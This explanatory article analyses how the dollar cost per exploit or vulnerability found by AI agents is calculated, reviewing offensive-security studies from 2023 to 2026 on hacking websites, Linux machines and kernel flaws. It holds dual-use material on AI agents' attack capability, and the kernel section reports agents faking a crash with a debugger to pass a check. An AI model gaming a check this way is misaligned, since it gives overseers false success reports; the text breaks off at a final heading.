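# The dollar cost of exploits and vulnerabilities found by AI agents

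## How a cost per exploit is calculated

Since 2023, researchers, AI companies and competition organisers have published figures for the dollar cost of using an AI agent to exploit a software flaw or find a previously unreported one. An agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools such as a terminal or a browser. The figures range from a few cents to many thousands of dollars, partly because the people who publish them divide different costs by different counts.

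A search's cost depends on whether you count only the run that found a flaw or every run. When Anthropic's researchers set an agent to look for flaws in the operating system OpenBSD, the run that found the most serious one cost under $50, while all thousand runs together cost under $20,000. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the lower figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody can know in advance which run will succeed.

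### Vulnerabilities, exploits and runs

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner does not allow. An exploit is a working input or program that uses a vulnerability to gain something, such as control of a machine or money. *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on 13 Android applications, includes a case that illustrates the difference. The phone app of Home Assistant, a home-automation platform, reports the phone's location to a server, which can unlock the front door when the phone arrives home. The vulnerability was that the app accepted location messages from any other app on the phone. One of the tested agents wrote the exploit, a malicious app that sent a false location.

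A cost per proof of concept and a cost per exploit measure different things. A proof of concept is an input that shows a vulnerability is real, for example by causing a crash, without giving an attacker anything useful. Turning it into an exploit can take much more work. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Every model could trigger the flaws, but the strongest, Claude Mythos Preview, managed to run code of its own choosing in only 21 cases.

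A known vulnerability, also called a one-day or N-day, has already been described publicly but remains dangerous on unpatched machines. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about. Some benchmark papers also use "zero-day" for a known flaw whose description is hidden from the agent, which is easier to arrange but does not produce a new discovery.

A scaffold is the code, prompts and tools that turn a model into an agent. A run is one attempt by an agent at one target.

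### The token bill for one run

Model providers charge by the token, a fragment of text usually somewhat shorter than a word. The token bill of a run is the charge for everything the model reads and writes during it. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, write the charge for a single call to the model as

C = p_r·R + p_w·W + p_u·U + p_o·O

R is the number of already processed tokens read from the provider's cache, W is the number of new input tokens written to the cache for later calls, U is the number of new input tokens that are not cached, and O is the number of output tokens the model writes. Each p is the price per token of that kind. In late 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 on Amazon's cloud cost $0.22 per million tokens read from the cache, $5.50 per million written to it, $4.40 per million uncached input tokens and $22 per million output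 tokens.

Cached text is thus a hundred times cheaper than output, but it still accounts for most of the cost of long runs. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the scaffold resends the entire history at every step. In an invented example where each step adds 1,000 new tokens, a 100-step run processes 100,000 new tokens for $0.55 and rereads 4.95 million old ones for $1.09. Over 200 steps, the new tokens cost $1.10 and the rereading costs $4.38. The cost of rereading grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. In the longest runs that Park and colleagues analysed, it accounted for up to 73% of the total.

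Costs also vary a good deal between runs at the same target. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, gave eight models 500 software-repair tasks, with four runs at each. On the same task, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. The models also generally used more tokens on tasks that all of them failed than on tasks that all of them solved. The researchers think this is probably because models cannot reliably recognise a hopeless task and stop. If the same pattern holds for attacking software, the cost of a successful run is a poor guide to the cost of failed ones.

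### From a run to a success

Let c be the average cost of a run, failures included, and p the success rate per run, i.e. the share of all runs that succeed. Someone who repeats independent runs until one succeeds always pays for at least one run and, with probability 1 − p, is then back at the start. The expected number of runs n therefore satisfies n = 1 + (1 − p)n, which gives n = 1/p. The expected cost per success is

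c / p

At $4 a run and a success rate of 20%, a success takes five runs on average and costs $20.

It helps to split the formula. If a successful run costs s on average and a failed one f, then c/p equals s + f(1 − p)/p. The s is the price with hindsight, and the remainder pays for the failures. With a success rate of one in a thousand, 999 failed runs stand behind each success and s hardly matters. (The OpenBSD total also paid for several dozen lesser findings, so charging all of it to the one serious flaw would err in the other direction.)

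*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) formalizes c/p for language models in general. It defines a model's cost-of-pass on a problem as the expected cost of one attempt divided by the probability of a correct answer. To estimate it, one makes repeated independent attempts at the same problem with the same settings, multiplies the average number of tokens by their price, adds any other charges such as fees for outside tools, and divides the total by the observed success rate. The paper's tests used arithmetic, mathematics and knowledge questions, not computer security problems. The paper also includes a human expert as an option, at the price of the expert's time, so the cheapest option always has a finite cost, even on a problem that no model can solve.

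The formula gives an average, and a single buyer may pay much more. At a success rate of 10%, the first success takes ten runs on average, but all of the first ten runs fail 35% of the time. A buyer who wants a 95% chance of at least one success has to budget for 29 runs.

The calculation also relies on an unstated assumption that recognising a success costs nothing. This is roughly true when a program can check the result, e.g. by testing whether the agent retrieved a secret file, but much less true when the agent reports a possible flaw in writing and a person has to work out whether it exists.

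### Success in at least one of five runs

Many papers give pass@5, the share of targets on which at least one of five runs succeeds. The measure comes from tests of code-writing models; *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces it to the paper in which Chen and colleagues presented OpenAI's Codex. For a single target with success rate p,

pass@5 = 1 − (1 − p)^5

since five independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^5. If researchers have made more than five runs, they can use all of them. The estimator in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) amounts to taking every possible group of five from the recorded runs and counting the share of groups that contain a success.

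Pass@5 is useful for measuring whether an agent can do a task at all within five tries, but using it as p in the cost formula understates the cost, because it divides the price of one run by the success rate of five. If each run costs $4 and succeeds 20% of the time, pass@5 is 67%, and the formula gives $5.95 per success instead of the correct $20. Stopping at the first success doesn't lower the cost per success. A buyer who does so, with a limit of five runs, pays for 3.36 runs on average, or $13.45, and succeeds 67% of the time, which again works out to $20 per success.

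In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), an agent built on GPT-4 succeeded in 40% of runs and had a pass@5 of 86.7%. The paper correctly divides the average cost of $3.52 a run by 40% to get $8.80 per exploit. Dividing by pass@5 would have given $4.06.

### Several targets and one average

That 40% is an average over 15 vulnerabilities, two of which the agent never exploited. An average like this can hide the differences between vulnerabilities, which are most of what a buyer would want to know.

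If an agent attacks two targets at $4 a run and succeeds in 80% of runs on one and 10% on the other, an exploit costs an average of $5 on the easy target and $40 on the hard one. With equal numbers of runs on each, the pooled success rate is 45%, and $4 divided by 45% is $8.89. This is the average cost per success, and eight out of nine successes come from the easy target. Somebody who needs one exploit for each target should expect to pay $45, or $22.50 per exploit.

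A target that the agent can never exploit has no finite cost per exploit, because p is zero. Adding such a target to the pair lowers the pooled rate to 30% and gives $13.33 per success, which hides the fact that the agent cannot exploit one of the targets. Researchers cannot observe that p is zero, only that every run so far has failed. Ten failures in ten runs are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a success rate of up to 26%. At $4 a run, researchers can therefore conclude only that an exploit for this target probably costs at least $15.

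### The full cost

Running the model is only part of the work. The full cost of a finding is

(token bill + computing + share of engineering + human checking) / confirmed findings

Computing costs cover the machines that run the target software and those the agent uses to try things out. Engineering costs cover the labour to build the scaffold and test environment, and a campaign should include only a share of them if the same system will be reused. The cost of human checking must include time spent on reports that turn out to be wrong. A confirmed finding is a reported vulnerability that a person or a reliable automatic test has shown to be real.

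A hypothetical campaign shows how much the figure depends on which costs are counted and whether they are divided by reports or confirmed findings. An agent makes 1,000 runs at $4 each and produces 100 reports, of which 25 are confirmed. The tokens cost $4,000, or $40 per report and $160 per confirmed finding. Computing adds $500. The scaffold cost $60,000 to build and will be used for 20 campaigns, so this campaign's share is $3,000. An expert spends an hour reviewing each report at $100 an hour, which adds $10,000. The total is $17,500, or $700 per confirmed finding. If the scaffold is used only for this campaign, the cost rises to $2,980 per confirmed finding.

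### The choices that move a figure most

Of these choices, what to count in the denominator usually affects the cost per exploit most. Zhang and colleagues spent $6,973 on 500 runs. In 124 of them, the agent's exploit broke a security rule that the researchers had written a test for. Those 124 successes involved only 19 distinct vulnerabilities, three of which accounted for 57 of the successes.

| Unit counted | Number | Token bill per unit |
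|---|---|---|
| Run | 500 | $13.95 |
| Successful run | 124 | $56 |
| Distinct vulnerability | 19 | $367 |

When a paper reports a cost per target, or per "case", the reader has to calculate the cost per exploit by dividing the total cost by the number of successes. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026), for instance, gives $20.91 per case for one of its agents on a benchmark of 869 cases. The agent succeeded on 157, so the average cost per success was about $116.

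The choice of unit can also lower the figure. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes LLMVD.js, a system that searches published JavaScript packages for four kinds of flaw. The system cost an average of $0.089 per package scanned. For the packages it exploited, the average was $0.084, which excludes the money spent on the others. The total cost divided by the number of valid exploits was $0.050, because the system often wrote several exploits for one package.

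The cost per exploit also depends on what counts as a success. In a sample of 260 recently published packages, LLMVD.js's exploits passed automatic tests for 84 packages but passed manual inspection for only 36. The inspection followed strict rules that may have excluded some real flaws. Counting only the exploits that passed inspection raises the cost per finding by a factor of 2.3, not including the inspectors' pay.

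*Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how the cost per exploit changes with the scaffold and the standard of success. DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted ten tasks that asked for an input that crashes a program. In the scaffold OpenCode, it solved all ten for $8.58, or $0.86 each. In Cybench, it solved five for $49.34, or $9.87 each. A stricter standard also requires that the input not crash the repaired version of the program, which suggests that the agent hit the intended flaw. By that standard, the costs rose to $1.07 and $16.45 per solved task. Each scaffold had only one run per task, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but luck alone is unlikely to explain a more than tenfold gap with the same model.

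The c in c/p should be the mean cost of a run, not the median. The median run in *MobileCybench* cost $10.95, three dollars less than the mean, because a few long runs were very expensive. The median is the cost of a typical run, but multiplying it by 500 runs gives $5,475, about $1,500 less than the actual bill.

The cost per exploit depends on whose costs are counted. Zhang and colleagues state that their total excludes host computing, storage, and the labour of writing 495 security tests, sorting the findings by hand and reporting them to maintainers. It also covers only the scored runs, not the pilot runs they used to design the tests. They priced one of the models at its launch rates, and a different price list would change the cost of the same runs. Token bills leave out the hours maintainers spend reading the reports and repairing the software, because somebody else pays for them.

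## The first figures, 2023–2024: token bills divided by success rates

The first prices for exploits by AI agents came from two small research groups, one in Vienna and one at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. In 2023 and 2024 they published four studies in which agents, mostly built on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, attacked 12 to 15 targets per study. All four studies divide the price of the tokens by the number of successes, which is the c/p of the previous section. Their main results range from $1.54 to $24.40 per success, but the tasks differed greatly in difficulty.

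### Twelve Linux machines

In *LLMs as Hackers*, Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023) tested privilege escalation on Linux, turning an ordinary user account into root, the account that controls the whole machine. Attackers often have to do this after they first break in. They prepared 12 virtual machines, each with a single weakness, usually a setup mistake. On one machine the root password was "root", and on another it was in a text file about a vacation.

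The scaffold prompted the model for a command, ran it on the machine, and fed the output back to get the next command, until the agent gained root access or reached the round limit. A program detected success from the text on the screen, so nobody had to judge the runs by hand.

The first version of the study appeared in October 2023. The dollar figures come from a later revision with newer models and up to 60 rounds per machine, and the researchers priced those runs at July 2025 rates. In the cheapest GPT-4-Turbo configuration without human hints, the agent tried each of the 12 machines once and became root on eight. The 12 runs, including the four failures, used 724,900 input tokens at $10 per million and 169,100 output tokens at $30 per million, which comes to $12.32, or $1.54 per success.

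In this configuration, the model rewrote a short summary of what it knew about the machine after each command, and the next prompt contained only that summary instead of the full command history. With the full history and the same limit of about 8,000 tokens per prompt, the agent used three times as many input tokens and succeeded on only four machines, at $5.45 per success. When Happe and colleagues raised the limits to 128,000 tokens and 120 rounds, the agent again succeeded on eight machines, but the bill rose to $91.44, or $11.43 per success, seven times the cost with summaries.

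Choosing the $1.54 configuration after seeing the results also relies on hindsight. The study's six GPT-4-Turbo configurations without human hints cost $164.42 in total and produced 35 successes, an average of $4.70 per success. With one run per machine, some of the difference between configurations may also be luck.

Hints also changed the cost. For each machine, the researchers wrote a one-line hint about where to look, for example that there might be an exploitable program of a certain kind. With hints, the cheapest GPT-4-Turbo configuration succeeded on ten machines at $0.79 each. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, solved no machines without hints and two with them, at half a cent each. When the researchers pasted a long guide to hacking Linux into every GPT-4-Turbo prompt, nine successes cost $256, or about $28 each, even with hints. These figures exclude the time of the person who knows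 the weakness well enough to write the hint.

### Fifteen websites

In February 2024 the Illinois group published the first of its three studies, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024). The group built 15 websites with one vulnerability each and isolated them from the internet. The simplest sites were open to textbook attacks such as SQL injection, in which the attacker types database commands into a form. One of the hardest required the agent to work out a database's structure from a site that returned no error messages.

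The agent had a browser, a terminal, a tool for running Python code and six documents about web hacking. The researchers set a goal for each site, such as stealing private user data, but did not tell the agent which vulnerability to look for. They gave it five runs of up to ten minutes on each site. It reached the goal in 32 of the 75 runs (42.7%) and at least once on 11 of the 15 sites.

The researchers measured the token cost of five runs, which averaged $4.189. Dividing that by the 42.7% success rate gives $9.81, the expected cost of a successful hack. They describe this figure as the cost "to attempt a hack on a website", but an attempt cost $4.19.

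Five runs are a small sample for an average. Costs vary even between runs of the same task, and these sites also differed. On successful runs, the agent used an average of five tool calls for one site and 48 for another. If the five measured runs were on easier sites than the 75 runs as a whole, $9.81 is too low.

The paper gives the success rate for each site, which shows how the cost of a success varied around the average. If every run cost $4.19, a success cost $4.19 on the two sites where the agent never failed and about $21 on the three where it succeeded once in five runs. The agent never succeeded on four sites. All 75 runs would have cost $314, or about $29 for each of the 11 sites breached.

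A buyer would probably make fewer than 75 runs. If they stopped at the first success on each site and gave up after five failures, then at the paper's success rates they would expect to make about 42 runs and breach about ten sites for $176, or $18 per breached site. Nearly half of that money would go to the four sites where no run succeeded.

The results for the weaker GPT-3.5 show how a cost per success can mislead. It succeeded in only two of 75 runs (2.7%), both on the same simple SQL injection. At the prices Happe and colleagues used, GPT-3.5 cost about a twentieth as much per token as GPT-4-Turbo. If its runs also cost a twentieth as much as GPT-4's, each success cost about $7.90, less than the $9.81 for GPT-4. But GPT-3.5 breached only one site and failed in every run on the other ten that GPT-4 breached.

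The researchers also tried the agent on about 50 real websites, chosen because they looked old and poorly maintained. It found one vulnerability, which would let an attacker run a script in a visitor's browser. The site stored no personal information, and the researchers could not reach its creator. The paper doesn't give a cost for this search, but a rough estimate is $210 for the single finding, assuming one run per site at $4.19 a run. In the sandboxed test, by contrast, every site was known to contain a vulnerability, so no run could be wasted on a secure one.

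### Fifteen known vulnerabilities

Two months later Fang and colleagues published the $8.80 figure. They had collected 15 known vulnerabilities in real open-source software, rather than using purpose-built websites again. Fourteen came from the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each flaw a number and a short description. These included flaws in WordPress plugins, a Python package and a tool for running software in isolated containers. The fifteenth came from an academic paper on attacks that send an online shop several requests at once. Thieves used a form of this attack to take $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange.

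The researchers reproduced each vulnerability on an isolated system, gave the agent its description, and read the results to decide by hand whether it had succeeded. An average run used 347,000 input tokens and 1,700 output tokens, so the cost per run was

347,000 × $10 / 1,000,000 + 1,700 × $30 / 1,000,000 = $3.47 + $0.05 = $3.52

Input tokens made up almost all of the cost, because the agent's tools returned whole web pages and terminal logs, while the agent wrote very little.

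Five runs at each of 15 targets make 75 runs, which at $3.52 cost $264. Thirty of them succeeded, hence the $8.80.

But the 30 successes involved only 13 different vulnerabilities. Dividing the $264 by 13 gives $20.31 for each vulnerability that the agent exploited at least once. This figure is calculated from the paper's data and does not appear in the paper. A buyer who stopped after the first success on each vulnerability would pay somewhat less, because 17 of the 30 successes were repeats.

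The paper also gives the average number of steps per target, which helps in estimating what the failures cost. The agent took an average of 37 steps per run on the two vulnerabilities it never exploited and 22 on the other 13. One of the two was in a web application whose menus the agent could not navigate, and the other had a description in Chinese. These two targets received 13% of the runs but took 20% of the steps. Steps are only a rough measure of tokens, but they suggest that runs on the targets the agent never exploited cost more than the $3.52 average.

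In a second experiment the researchers removed the descriptions, so the agent had to find each vulnerability before exploiting it. It exploited only one of the 15 within five runs. It identified the right vulnerability in a third of cases but usually couldn't exploit it.

The paper gives no cost for this experiment, but the runs probably cost about the same as those with the descriptions, since the agent took a similar number of steps (21.3 per run, compared with 24.3). The one exploited vulnerability would then have cost roughly $264. This figure is again calculated from the paper's data, and it should be compared with the $20 per vulnerability, not the $8.80 per success. By this estimate, an exploited vulnerability cost about 13 times as much without the description.

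The $264 figure is very uncertain because it depends on a single success out of 15. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends to almost a third. At that rate, the cost would have been about $55 per vulnerability.

### Fourteen vulnerabilities without descriptions

In the third Illinois study, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) tried to improve on that result. They use "zero-day" in the benchmark sense. The 14 vulnerabilities were all in the public catalogue, but GPT-4's training data ended before they were published, and the researchers withheld the descriptions.

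The researchers thought that a single agent had trouble switching from one line of attack to another, so they divided the work. A planning agent explored the website and decided what to try. A manager then chose among six specialised agents, each with instructions and documents for one kind of attack or tool, and could run them again with better instructions after reading what they had done. In one example, the team ran nine sessions against a single website, three each for script injection, SQL injection and making an administrator's browser send a forged request.

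The average run of the whole team cost $4.39, not much more than the single agent's $3.52. This may be partly because the scaffold removed images, styling and other irrelevant code from web pages before the model read them. The team succeeded in 18% of runs, so the average cost per success was about $24.40 ($4.39 / 0.18).

The system exploited about six of the 14 vulnerabilities (42%) within five runs each. At $4.39 per run, the 70 runs come to $307, or about $51 for each vulnerability exploited.

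Zhu and colleagues also ran the earlier single agent, without descriptions, on the same 14 targets. It succeeded in about 4% of runs, a rate 4.3 times lower than the team's. If its runs still cost $3.52, each success cost about $84, so the team was cheaper per success despite costing slightly more per run. The single agent exploited about three of the 14 vulnerabilities, at around $82 each. The figure from the earlier set was much higher, at $264, even though the two sets had four vulnerabilities in common, so figures from so few targets can vary widely.

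The researchers also tested two open models, Llama 3.1 405B at $0.30 per run and Qwen 2.5 72B at $1.41, and neither ever succeeded. The test was too small to show that Llama costs more per success than GPT-4, because seventy runs at $0.30 cost $21, less than one success with GPT-4. Llama also refused the task in 31% of cases, so some of its failures were not due to a lack of skill.

The table compares the four studies. The last column is calculated from the papers' data, and the row for Linux machines gives the cheapest GPT-4-Turbo configuration without hints.

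| Study | Targets | Runs | Cost per run | Success rate | Cost per success | Cost per distinct vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux machines, Happe and colleagues | 12 | 12 | $1.03 | 67% | $1.54 | $1.54 |
| Websites, Fang and colleagues | 15 | 75 | $4.19 | 42.7% | $9.81 | $29 |
| Known vulnerabilities, Fang and colleagues | 15 | 75 | $3.52 | 40% | $8.80 | $20 |
| Descriptions withheld, Zhu and colleagues | 14 | 70 | $4.39 | 18% | $24.40 | $51 |

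### What the figures include

These low prices include the cost of failed runs. In the study of known vulnerabilities, 45 of the 75 runs failed. At the average price per run, those failures cost $158 of the $264 total, or $5.28 of every $8.80. Without them, the researchers would have reported about $3.50. According to the website paper, its $9.81 also includes failures, and Happe and colleagues divided the bill for all 12 machines by the number solved.

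The figures leave out the cost of earlier runs, such as those used to test prompts. The website paper describes its "best-performing prompt" and lists the ways agents tended to fail without the right instructions, so the researchers must have tried other prompts first.

Human work is the larger omission. All three Illinois papers count tokens only, although people did at least four other things.

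First, the researchers chose the targets. Fang and colleagues excluded closed-source software because they could not reproduce its vulnerabilities, then dropped many open-source candidates because of missing components, broken installations and vague descriptions. Zhu and colleagues kept only vulnerabilities they had exploited by hand. If each took an expert only half an hour at $50 an hour, as the group assumes elsewhere, exploiting 14 vulnerabilities by hand would cost $350, more than the agents' entire token bill of about $307.

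Someone also had to install the vulnerable software and, for some targets, give the agent a user account. An attacker would avoid part of this work because the target already exists but, unlike the researchers, would have to find one that is still vulnerable.

The figures of $9.81 and $24.40 per success also exclude the labour of collecting documents for the agents, which the researchers gathered from the web by hand. The website agent had six documents, and each specialised agent in the later study had five or six. Without them, the agent team's success rate per run was 2.1 times lower, so at the same price per run, a success would have cost $51 instead of $24.40. In the website study, removing such aids cut the share of sites breached within five runs from 73% to as little as 13%.

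Finally, people judged the results in both studies of real software. At $50 an hour, $3.52 buys a little over four minutes of an expert's time. If reading the record of an average run took longer than that, judging the runs cost more than making them. The task was not always simple, either. In one of the runs that Zhu and colleagues describe, an agent successfully attacked a website through a script-injection flaw, but it was a different flaw from the one in the catalogue. Only someone who knew both could tell them apart. (In a later session of the same run, the agent exploited the right one.)

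Leaving out the cost of engineering is partly justified. The agent for known vulnerabilities had 91 lines of code, including the lines for debugging, and the website agent had 85. Both used existing software for the browser, the tools and the loop in which the model acts, so a competent programmer could probably have written either one quickly. Eight hours of work at $50 an hour would have added $400 to the study of known vulnerabilities, or $13 per success. That is more than the tokens cost, but the same code would work on the next thousand targets, so the engineering cost per success would soon be negligible. This argument is weaker for the later system, which has a planner, a manager and six specialists, and it doesn't apply to judging results, which somebody has to do again for every run.

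The papers also do not present the figures as full costs. Fang and colleagues write that their numbers are "only meant to highlight trends in costs". The website paper adds that a full analysis would require knowledge of how criminal organisations work, and the third paper says that its estimates do not cover a complete real-world attack. These caveats are a reasonable defence of the papers, but they do not justify quoting $8.80 as the price of an exploit, since that figure leaves out the description, the prepared target and the person who checked the result.

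### The comparison with human testers

Each Illinois paper also compares the agent's cost with that of a security expert. The expert costs eight times as much for the websites, 2.8 times as much for the known vulnerabilities, and about three times as much when the descriptions were withheld. All three comparisons use estimated hours and pay of $50 an hour, based on an assumed salary of $100,000 a year.

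For the websites, the researchers performed several of the attacks themselves and estimated that checking a site for one vulnerability takes about 20 minutes. They assumed that an expert would need five attempts, or about $80 of work. The factor of eight depends heavily on that assumption, because an expert who guessed right the first time would cost $17. They assumed 30 minutes, or $25, for each known vulnerability and 1.5 hours, or $75, for each vulnerability without a description.

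Nobody timed an expert on any of these targets. The comparison also assumes that the expert always succeeds, while the agent's figure is an average that gives more weight to easy targets. For a client who wants one working exploit for each vulnerability, the agent's cost is closer to $20, compared with $25 for the expert. The agent's advantage then falls from 2.8 times to 1.2 times, and it disappears if the expert needs 24 minutes instead of 30. When no descriptions are provided, the same adjustment reduces the advantage from about three times to 1.5 times.

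Other corrections favour the agent. An employee costs more than their salary, and a client who hires a security firm pays much more than the tester earns. Happe and colleagues found that penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems, earn an average of $53 an hour, and estimated that clients pay three times that, or $159. At that rate, half an hour of a tester's time costs about $80. The Illinois papers could have reported a much larger advantage for the agent by using the client's rate.

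Of the four studies, only the one on Linux machines includes a human result for comparison. A professional penetration tester worked on the same 12 machines for about an hour and gained root access on nine, one more than the best GPT-4-Turbo configurations without hints. Each success cost $5.89 at the tester's salary, or $17.67 at the price charged to the client. One of the nine was easier than it should have been because the tester recognised a password from an earlier machine.

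The agent's $1.54 is well below the tester's $5.89, but the average over all six configurations was $4.70, only a little cheaper than the tester, and the configuration with the largest memory cost almost twice as much as the tester. An employer with a tester on staff would save money only by choosing the right configuration in advance. A client paying $159 an hour would have saved money with any of the six, provided that eight machines (or four, in the worst configurations) were enough. The comparison relies on a single tester, and the machines were small exercises that took that person about five minutes each, so it is weak evidence about the cost of harder work.

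In December 2025, Lin, Jones and colleagues published a larger comparison with real working hours, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. Ten professional testers and several agents searched a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own scaffold, ARTEMIS, which directs a group of agents and checks their findings before submitting them, found nine valid vulnerabilities and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 an hour for a professional.

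This design avoids several weaknesses of the early studies. The researchers did not have to plant vulnerabilities or choose ones they could reproduce, and professionals did the work, so no one had to assume how many minutes it would take them. The two hourly rates are still not costs per finding. At $18 an hour against $60, the agent is cheaper per finding if it produces more than 30% as many valid findings per hour as the professional, and ARTEMIS's result suggests that it did so compared with most of the ten. But 18% of its submissions were not valid, and the $18 does not include the cost of having a person identify them.

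## Exploiting known vulnerabilities, 2025–2026: larger test sets and what counts as a success

With only 12 to 15 targets in a study, one or two lucky runs could change the cost per success substantially. From 2025 most researchers used larger sets, of 40 to almost 900 vulnerabilities, and wrote programs to judge the results, which made the averages more reliable but no easier to compare. The cost per success ranged from about ten cents to more than $250 across studies, mainly because researchers gave their agents different information and defined success differently.

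### Two benchmarks from 2025

In *CVE-Bench*, the Illinois group behind the $8.80 figure (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) moved to a larger set of 40 critical flaws in web applications. They ran three scaffolds on GPT-4o, with and without the public description of each flaw. A program on the target machine checked for eight results, such as a site that no longer responds, a stolen database table or an administrator login. Any one of them counted as a success.

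A run cost between $0.60 and $1.70 on average, failures included, but this is the price of an attempt. According to the paper's introduction, a team of agents at $1.70 a run exploited 13% of the flaws within five runs when it had the descriptions. Five runs at each of 40 flaws cost $340, or $68 for each of the five flaws exploited. (The results section puts the best rate with descriptions at 25%, which would halve that figure.)

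The test also counted attacks as successes when they did not use the described flaw. In a payroll application, the description pointed to one page, but the agent logged in as administrator through an easier flaw in the login form. That would still serve an attacker, but a researcher measuring the cost of exploiting the described flaw should count the run as a failure.

Setting up each application and exploiting it by hand took the researchers 5 to 24 hours. At $50 an hour, the rate they assumed in earlier papers, this work would cost $250 to $1,200 per flaw and at least $10,000 for the whole set. An agent attempted all 40 tasks once for less than $100.

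Many organisations pay outsiders a bounty for reporting vulnerabilities. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 vulnerabilities from 25 open-source projects, with bounties between $10 and $30,485. In the Exploit task, the agent received the details of the vulnerability and the program that would check its exploit. The exploit had to work on the vulnerable version and fail on the repaired one, which makes it harder to succeed through a different flaw. Each agent had up to three attempts.

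Each cost in the main table is the total for all 40 bounties, according to the appendix, although the table's caption describes it as token cost "per task". The most successful agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a simple scaffold, solved 27 bounties for $63.18, or $2.34 per solved bounty. GPT-4.1 in the same scaffold solved 22 for $5.49, or $0.25 per solved bounty.

In the Detect task, agents received the code and a running copy of the software but no information about the flaw. OpenAI's coding tool Codex, running the o3 model, solved five of the 40 for about $123, or $25 each. With the details of the flaw, it had solved 19 at $1.77 each. Each success therefore cost about 14 times as much without the details, close to the factor of 13 estimated above for GPT-4 in 2024. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the factor was over 50, and two of the eight agents never succeeded without the details.

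Running in Codex, o3 detected five flaws that had earned their original finders $3,720, thirty times what its tokens cost. All eight agents together spent $1,175 on the Detect task and found flaws worth $9,700, but that total repeats some bounties because several agents found the same flaw. With each bounty counted once, the total is $5,825, about five times the cost. The agents spent $624 on tokens to repair flaws whose awards, each counted once, total $14,794.

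These ratios are not profit margins, because every project in the test contained a flaw that somebody had already been paid for. A real bounty hunter also spends money on software where there is nothing to find. After finding a flaw, the hunter has to write a report and may spend weeks or months answering questions about it. The researchers put no value on the Exploit task because bounty programmes do not pay separately for exploits.

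### Crashing the Linux kernel

*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. All came from kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays people to exploit the kernel, so somebody had already shown that each one was exploitable. The agent received the patch, including the changed code and the developer's message about it. It then had to write a proof of concept, meaning a program that crashed the unpatched kernel, rather than an exploit.

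Two OpenAI models each made one run per vulnerability, with a ten-hour limit and no spending limit. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Successes out of 100 | Average successful run | Average failed run | Average run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, highest reasoning setting | 56 | $2.49 | $5.96 | $4.02 | $7.18 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex, medium setting | 47 | $2.57 | $6.52 | $4.66 | $9.91 |

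A failed run cost about two and a half times as much as a successful one, presumably because an agent can stop once it succeeds. Failed runs made up 65% of the total cost for GPT-5.1 Codex Max and 74% for GPT-5.1 Codex. GPT-5.1 Codex's most expensive successful run cost $14.30, and its most expensive failed run cost $31.30.

A time limit would save a little of this money, but not much, because the average failure lasted only 29 minutes. All successful runs of GPT-5.1 Codex Max ended within 34 minutes, while some failures lasted up to 71 minutes, so a 35-minute limit would have lost no successes. Nobody could have known that before the runs, but a buyer could apply the limit to future vulnerabilities.

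Trying again after a failure was expensive. When Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.1 Codex Max, it succeeded on seven vulnerabilities that it had missed the first time. A third run at the remaining 37 added one more, and further runs added none. The costs of these extra runs can be estimated from the averages in the table, supposing that a buyer repeats only the failures:

| Round | Vulnerabilities tried | New successes | Estimated bill | Cost per new success |
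|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 56 | $402 | $7 |
| Second | 44 | 7 | $238 | $34 |
| Third | 37 | 1 | $217 | $217 |

The success rate fell from 56% in the first round to 16% in the second, because the easy vulnerabilities had already been exploited. The $7.18 figure is therefore a poor guide to the cost of exploiting a particular vulnerability after one run has failed.

Race conditions, which appear only when two operations overlap in time in a certain way, were also harder to trigger. GPT-5.1 Codex Max triggered seven of 24, compared with 49 of the 76 other flaws. Based on the average costs of successful and failed attempts, each success cost about $17 for race conditions and $6 for the rest. Removing the developers' messages cut the model's overall success rate from 56% to 39%, which by the same method raises the cost per success from $7 to $12.

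The choice of test set had an effect of similar size. The researchers also ran the agent on 85 kernel flaws found by Syzbot, an automatic testing system. The agent triggered 57 at an average of $2.19 a run, or $3.27 per success, less than half the cost on the kernelCTF set. Automatic testing tends to miss flaws that depend on unpredictable timing or a complicated sequence of events, so a set built from its findings leaves out many of the expensive cases.

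In four cases, an agent faked a crash by using a debugger to change the kernel's memory or call its functions, and the researchers counted these as failures. They also read all the successful runs of GPT-5.1 Codex Max to confirm that each crash came from the intended flaw, but the costs do not include this review. A test that checked only for a crash would have been cheaper to run and given a slightly lower cost per success.

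### From a crash to an exploit

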